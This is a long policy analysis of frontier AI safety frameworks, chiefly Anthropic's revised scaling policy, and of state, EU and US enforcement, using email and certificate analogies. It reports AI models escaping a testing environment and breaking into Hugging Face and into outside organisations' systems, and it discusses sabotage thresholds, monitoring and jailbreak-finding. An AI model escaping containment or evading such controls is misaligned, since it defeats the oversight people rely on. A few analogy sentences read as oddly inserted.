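| What the company measures | Help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, evasion of human control |
| What it publishes | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions | Test results with major models | Test results with major models |
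| What a crossed threshold requires | Planned safeguards, and a delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release, and at the highest level during development too | Security measures, and a written safety argument before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and one designated officer | The leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
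| What lets it relax the rule | The board can approve a new version | It may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Its own measures may depend on what other developers adopt |

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and competitors' behaviour can affect what each company does next. OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to confirm that the risks have changed before making an adjustment, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

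Anthropic has revised its policy eight times and published a log of the changes, so its case shows in some detail what can happen to an if-then commitment as models get close to meeting its condition.

### The safeguards of May 2025

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and pledged to move up a level as its models became more dangerous. It described level 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

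Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest skills and resources from getting help making a chemical or biological weapon. Separate AI filters, called classifiers, check users' requests and the model's answers and enforce the rules by blocking dangerous content, much as a mail server refuses a message.

Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution when tests left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, rather than waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. GOV.UK similarly enforced its content policy without ever getting clean violation reports.

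The pledge was also fairly easy to keep, since Anthropic reports that level 3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations. Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the same month it had to meet it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the level 3 security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders, including those working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of users getting past the filters, rather than from theft by an employee. That is plausible, but the timing gives outsiders reason to be suspicious.

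Enforcement needs upkeep in AI safety too. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its assessment of the weapons risk, though to no higher than "low". The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) drew these details from a 186-page document. Some federal agencies likewise reached full compliance with the US email and web directive and then lost it.

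### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause. Its announcement explains why.

The tests were less decisive than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a model would help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies finish.

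Anthropic had the same trouble with research ability. Two weeks before version 3.0, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 has no threshold for automating entry-level research.

Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the safeguards that later levels would need. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It considers the highest level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined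 the policy's intent.

Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as models grew more dangerous. Some governments now require developers to publish frameworks, but Anthropic found little support for safety in the US federal government.

Competition made each of these problems worse. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

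Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It also promised regular risk reports, outside review of them in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes these goals as targets it will grade itself on rather than hard commitments.

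For one of those goals, Anthropic set out in February to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. A DMARC record at p=none has no specific, dated goal like this one. But Anthropic chose the goal and the measure, and graded the result itself.

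### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's own documents support the critics on the facts and show that its promise was clear and unconditional. In October 2024, it said version 2.0 of its policy kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it acknowledged that the earlier policy had applied regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen the danger of pausing alone when it promised to pause. Such a pledge is most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, because companies will often take easy precautions without one. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Version 3.0 says that the situation Anthropic feared, in which one careful developer stops and the others don't, "has not yet arisen".

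Anthropic replies that it always described the policy as a living document and changed it openly, before reaching the levels in question. It deserves credit for that openness, because outsiders would have had much more trouble noticing if it had kept the pause and quietly loosened the definitions. But the right to update a policy as knowledge improves does little to justify removing the policy's main consequence.

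The argument about competitors is stronger, because a pause by one developer could leave the world no safer. But as long as one reckless competitor remains, the same reasoning supports carrying on at almost any level of risk. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are equally risky. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Neither statement specifies a level of risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

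Anthropic seems to have withdrawn a promise that employees and policymakers could reasonably have relied on, and to have had some good reasons for doing so. ResearchGate also went back to report-only mode, but only after trying 29 times to enforce a content policy.

GovAI has mixed views on the new version of Anthropic's policy. One of its concerns is that a developer has an incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed. That incentive also existed under the old policy, and was arguably stronger because a declaration could have led to a pause. Removing the pause gives Anthropic less reason to be dishonest about its test results, but it also reduces the consequences of reporting them honestly.

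### What version 3.4 requires

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November. It has four thresholds.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the level 3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous |
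| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, with much stronger security |
| Sabotage by a model that people rely on and that has access to sensitive systems | Describe the model's abilities, its behaviour and the monitoring in risk reports | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
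| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Security research, full logs of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, published reports | A strong argument covering users, thieves, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

For both weapons thresholds, Anthropic's plan includes filters that block requests. Its plan for sabotage is close to monitor-only mode, because it commits only to describing the situation. In practice, Anthropic does more. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that confine the model, reviews of its code, classifiers that block some of its actions inside the company, and monitoring that examines its work afterwards. However, the policy allows Anthropic to change measures like these if it tracks and reports the change, and Anthropic should try not to increase the risk significantly.

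Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, which is the argument most open to abuse, the board and the trust must approve the report.

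The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give any advance notice. By contrast, Google usually gave site owners months of notice when it changed the rules for website certificates.

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

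If three companies are a few months apart and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are safe. A safety rule would be most useful in this situation. Anthropic may pause, as the policy has stated explicitly since version 3.1, but it doesn't have to. In a close race, the last two thresholds therefore nearly amount to an audit-only phase, in which a framework requires testing and disclosure but doesn't oblige anyone to stop.

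### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic changed its definition of the automated-research threshold twice in less than five months. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined the threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve, which is harder because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

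In the policy's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which makes a 9-fold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if a single year brings that much.

Under the July definition, Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI was contributing much. For the doubling to count, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely.

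In July, Anthropic also settled a disputed case by deciding that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, which would not show up as a level pace. The change makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made it five weeks before publishing a report that put the company just short of the threshold.

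In that report, on 14 August, Anthropic told the public that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. With the 9-fold baseline above, 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and it's hard to imagine a test that could reliably distinguish them.

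Anthropic's position then moved quickly, mostly in documents for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already missed one in this way, and might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
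| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company is heading. Anthropic reported in an amended prospectus that it had crossed its most serious threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

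Still, Anthropic did declare the threshold crossed, and it relied on forecasts when it could have waited for more data. This counts against the simplest version of the worry about incentives. (A company also has legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out of a prospectus.)

It's less clear which duties the declaration triggered. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. But Anthropic based its declaration on future models and doesn't think its newest released model qualifies, so the duty arguably hasn't started yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy. Anthropic said in the prospectus that it was still evaluating the implications.

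### What outside reviewers could tell the public

Anthropic has voluntarily let outsiders review its reports. In its February 2026 report, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. As of May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

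METR was more favourable about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A day after METR published its review, Ajeya Cotra, who works there but took no part in the project, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She judged from her reading of METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November.

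Experts who had read the same policy, some with access to confidential data, disagreed about whether a company had crossed a threshold. This disagreement doesn't arise when a mail server checks a message, because the message either has an aligned pass or it doesn't.

Anthropic also controls what the reviewers can publish. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in assessing Anthropic's pace of research, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and give its overall conclusions, which it did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

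Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But they worked only from the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's argument rather than its models.

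The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review at any time. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not demanded one, and he thought it should at least do so next time.

### A delay the policy did not require

On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called the decision proactive and not a response to any incident. Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

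Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days in legislation, more than four times as long.

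An audit-only phase would not have produced these consequences by itself, but the policy probably didn't require the delay. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably didn't have clear evidence of a lasting lead. The other commitment to delay applies only if every competitor is demonstrably safe. Anthropic seems to have acted at its own discretion, like a mail provider that refuses forged messages from a domain at p=none. This protects people while the provider keeps doing it, but they can't count on it continuing.

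The six-week delay also bears on the argument for dropping the pause, because it suggests that a short pause by one company is not commercially ruinous. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and he describes six weeks as very substantial in such a close race. But Anthropic judged that it could accept the delay, and its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's share price is poor evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else.

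Some of Anthropic's critics want much more. Nolan reports that on the day of the company's stock-market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and listed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, which could have made the model look less capable than it was. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk.

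Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its explanation that the shorter schedule led to rushed tests is believable. But Anthropic set the new deadline itself after missing the old one, whereas GlobalSign and the other certificate authorities could ask for more time as Google's logging deadline approached, and Google decided whether to grant it.

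Few companies publish this much about their failures, so researchers comparing them must rely on what each one chooses to disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight pledges made in 2023, using a detailed rubric that gave credit only for publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

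A score of zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. The difference matters most for security, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor protection, but outsiders who want to check whether a company keeps its commitments will find it hard to tell which is the case.

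*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 per cent. The scores are based on the written frameworks, so a company with careful engineers but a vague policy would lose marks. Most of the companies had not named a capability at which they would pause development, which was one of the most common gaps and bears directly on enforcement.

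## Who can make AI developers act on their thresholds

Anthropic's executives chose to delay its next model in November 2026. The public can count on such a decision only if somebody outside the company can force it. That outsider must be able to tell when a developer has ignored its own threshold, have the power to impose a consequence, and be willing to accept the downsides of imposing it.

Google met all three conditions when it made certificate logging compulsory. Chrome could check every certificate itself and block pages whose certificates weren't logged, and Google accepted that some users might switch browsers. An AI threshold is much harder to check, as the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold showed, so checking is the weakest part of most outside pressure on AI developers.

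### What California can penalise

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to require standard safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

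Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four main obligations. A large developer must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect employees who report serious dangers. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what safeguards it would then apply. California Legislature's *SB 53* sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

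In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). For example, if a developer pledged in its framework to hold back any model that crosses its weapons threshold until new safeguards were ready, then released such a model without them, the state's attorney general could sue. Under a purely voluntary framework, the developer would risk only criticism.

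Developers write their own frameworks, and a developer that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" could probably release a model without safeguards and break no rule. A precise promise therefore exposes a developer to legal risk that a vague one would not. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* to meet SB 53. It is separate from the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic describes as voluntary and as sometimes going beyond what regulation requires. There is a practical case for keeping them separate, since the law covers a fixed set of risks and Anthropic's thinking changes faster than a statute. But a promise that is prominent in the voluntary policy can be missing from the document that California can most easily enforce.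 The commitment to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy.

SB 53 gives voluntary policies some indirect force, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. However, according to a California State Assembly analysis, the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a company that sincerely made a promise and later dropped it.

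### An incident below the reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The definitions are probably the reason. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software platform normally injures nobody. According to the California Legislature, amendments to an earlier, broader draft limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

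This removes much of the value of reporting, because a state that learns of a loss of control only after someone is hurt has missed the warnings that might have prevented the injury.

Lawmakers also weakened the bill by dropping a requirement for outside audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes these changes to lobbying by the technology industry. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted Wiener's original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

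The loss of whistleblower protection matters more for AI than for email, because anyone can look up a DMARC record, but often only a developer's own staff know that it skipped a test. The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack and that executives had pushed for faster testing. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group of people the law covers. Morrison Foerster mentions notices of rights only for employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection.

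California also has limited information about models that developers use internally. The threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic said it had met in November, largely concerns such models. Developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential. From January 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The California Legislature requires it to combine and anonymise them, so the report will show how many incidents happened but not which companies were responsible.

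The best defence of SB 53 is that the state didn't know enough in 2025 to write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a large group of policy researchers, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Developers design and disclose their own practices, and government bodies check the claims. The report urges California to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Finding people to do this checking may be difficult, since AI developers hire from the same field. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

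### New York and Illinois add a regulator and an auditor

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that haven't taken effect yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
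| Must a large developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Includes the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million in one law firm's account | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's amended RAISE Act explicitly requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). The size of the penalty is less clear. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while Cooley lists penalties among the amended act's important additions to the California model.

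New York's choice of regulator could matter more than the size of its fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write and enforce rules. If many developers publish vague frameworks, the department might be able to demand more detail without new legislation. California's attorney general, by contrast, can only sue over the text a developer has published.

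Illinois requires a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance, which neither of the other two states does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could look inside the company to find out whether it ran the tests in its framework and what it did with the results.

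The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may not want to lose the client. The audit also measures compliance rather than safety, so a company could pass every year with a framework that commits it to very little. Still, an annual audit would have caught simple lapses such as a late round of tests, and it might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers before eleven months had passed.

These states can influence developers across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Few developers would give up that much revenue or maintain separate safety practices for customers elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) therefore describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. Congress could still override them, as the White House urged in March 2026.

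### Europe's year without penalties

The EU's AI Act gave its rules for general-purpose models an audit-only phase with an end date. The duties of companies that provide these models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains.

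Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision during that year was very cooperative. Developers could use the time to draft documents and decide whether to sign the EU's code of practice, which is one way to show compliance.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on schedule. A package of amendments postponed other parts of the act, moving the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Less than two weeks before its powers started, the Commission adopted detailed procedures for using them, including rules on how it can get access to a model for evaluation (Sorainen's *European Legal Update*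 (2026)).

The Commission acts through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can take a model off the European market.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 companies, so there may have been more than one round. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de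 sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was time for AI providers "to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

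In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that they concerned the Hugging Face hack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient, and without legal powers it would have had to accept them anyway.

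*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act mainly regulates models that companies offer on the European market, so a model that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it in America is a hard case. If the companies challenged the requests and won, the Commission would have little power over the internal use of AI, which the automated-research thresholds cover.

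The AI Office also has few people to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If Mills's count is right, that is about one person for each company that received questions. The US Department of Homeland Security, by comparison, could check federal domains with automatic scans.

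*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI also notified the EU under the act. The AI Office has since opened channels for public complaints, whistleblower reports, and objections from companies that build products on another company's model. These channels could help a small team decide what to investigate.

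In late November the Commission was still questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Less than four months is a short time for such an investigation. The end of an audit-only phase gives a regulator the right to act, but the Commission has not yet shown that it will use its strongest powers against a company whose products millions of Europeans rely on.

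### What a fine is worth

A developer that cares only about money will obey its threshold when the cost of obeying (*C*) is less than the fine for ignoring it (*F*) multiplied by the chance of having to pay that fine (*p*), or *C* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and its framework requires it to delay a new model by six weeks. Customers can keep using the old model, so the delay costs only 1 per cent of the revenue it would have earned in that time, or about $11.5 million. (These figures are invented.)

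| Penalty | Maximum for one violation lasting six weeks | Chance of paying it that would make obeying cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | Not even certainty is enough |
| Proposed federal bill | $10.5 million | Not even certainty is enough, but it comes close |
| European Union | $300 million | About 4 per cent |

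The bill proposed by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A daily penalty suits this kind of breach because the developer's gain from skipping a delay also grows by the day.

The comparison slightly overstates the threat of EU fines. The EU fines companies for breaching the act's own duties, such as the duty to reduce serious risks, and a company that breaks its own policy doesn't automatically breach the act. The largest fines are also unlikely for a first offence. The table slightly understates the threat in California, since a court might find several violations in one episode, though it would need to find twelve before the delay would cost the company less than the fines. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also embarrass the company and might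 help private plaintiffs.

Even so, a state penalty of this size won't make a developer give up a large commercial advantage. It may make the developer publish a document on time or run a test it had skipped. Those steps are worthwhile, but a developer can take them and still release the model.

### A promise and an order from Washington

The US government has tried both a voluntary agreement and direct force. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with President Donald Trump. Duball describes a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies would monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking, and have a board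 committee review progress reports.

The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described the agreement as a start.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the self-regulation a positive step in many ways but acknowledges that it leaves some questions about frontier AI unanswered. At least one advantage it has over legislation is that it is already in place. Trump opposes a federal AI law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that AI's progress had made Congress's earlier proposals obsolete.

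Companies have a patchy record on their 2023 White House pledges, which is a discouraging sign for the new agreement. Independent audits could make the new agreement easier to check than those pledges were. But an auditor who found that a company had ignored a threshold would report to that company's board, which could choose to do nothing.

The government used far more power on 12 June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and notes that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

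An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result works like a licensing system. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what remained uncertain, including which models the framework covered, how a review would work, and whether it was truly voluntary. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

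The withdrawal showed that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days, without a new law and with little downside for itself. It did much less to make developers act on their thresholds. Google published its logging policy long before Chrome blocked anything, so a certificate authority knew how to avoid the penalty. A developer that doesn't know the government's criteria can't avoid a withdrawal by testing carefully or following its own framework, so it has more reason to stay on good terms with the officials who decide.

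### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more predictable system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block training it judged too risky. The law would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days, the period Amodei suggested, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

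The plan would largely solve the problem of detecting non-compliance, since resident evaluators could watch tests as they happened. It would also ease Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because a legal waiting period would bind every American developer at once, though not those in China.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it was meant to control, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A company preparing to go public can afford to host evaluators and write long risk assessments, but a new competitor may not be able to. Anthropic's experts would also have a lot of influence over the technical definitions, because few people outside the largest developers know enough to write them.

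But the waiting period would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei is also asking to give officials a power they could use to stop Anthropic's training, only months after the Commerce Department withdrew two of Anthropic's models. A rule can benefit an established company and still reduce a danger. Visa and Mastercard had commercial reasons for making merchants use HTTPS, and the requirement made shoppers safer.

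Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture depends mostly on details that Congress would have to settle. The charge would be much weaker if small developers were exempt until they trained a model near the frontier and if someone other than the companies chose the thresholds. Paying the evaluators from public funds would also help.

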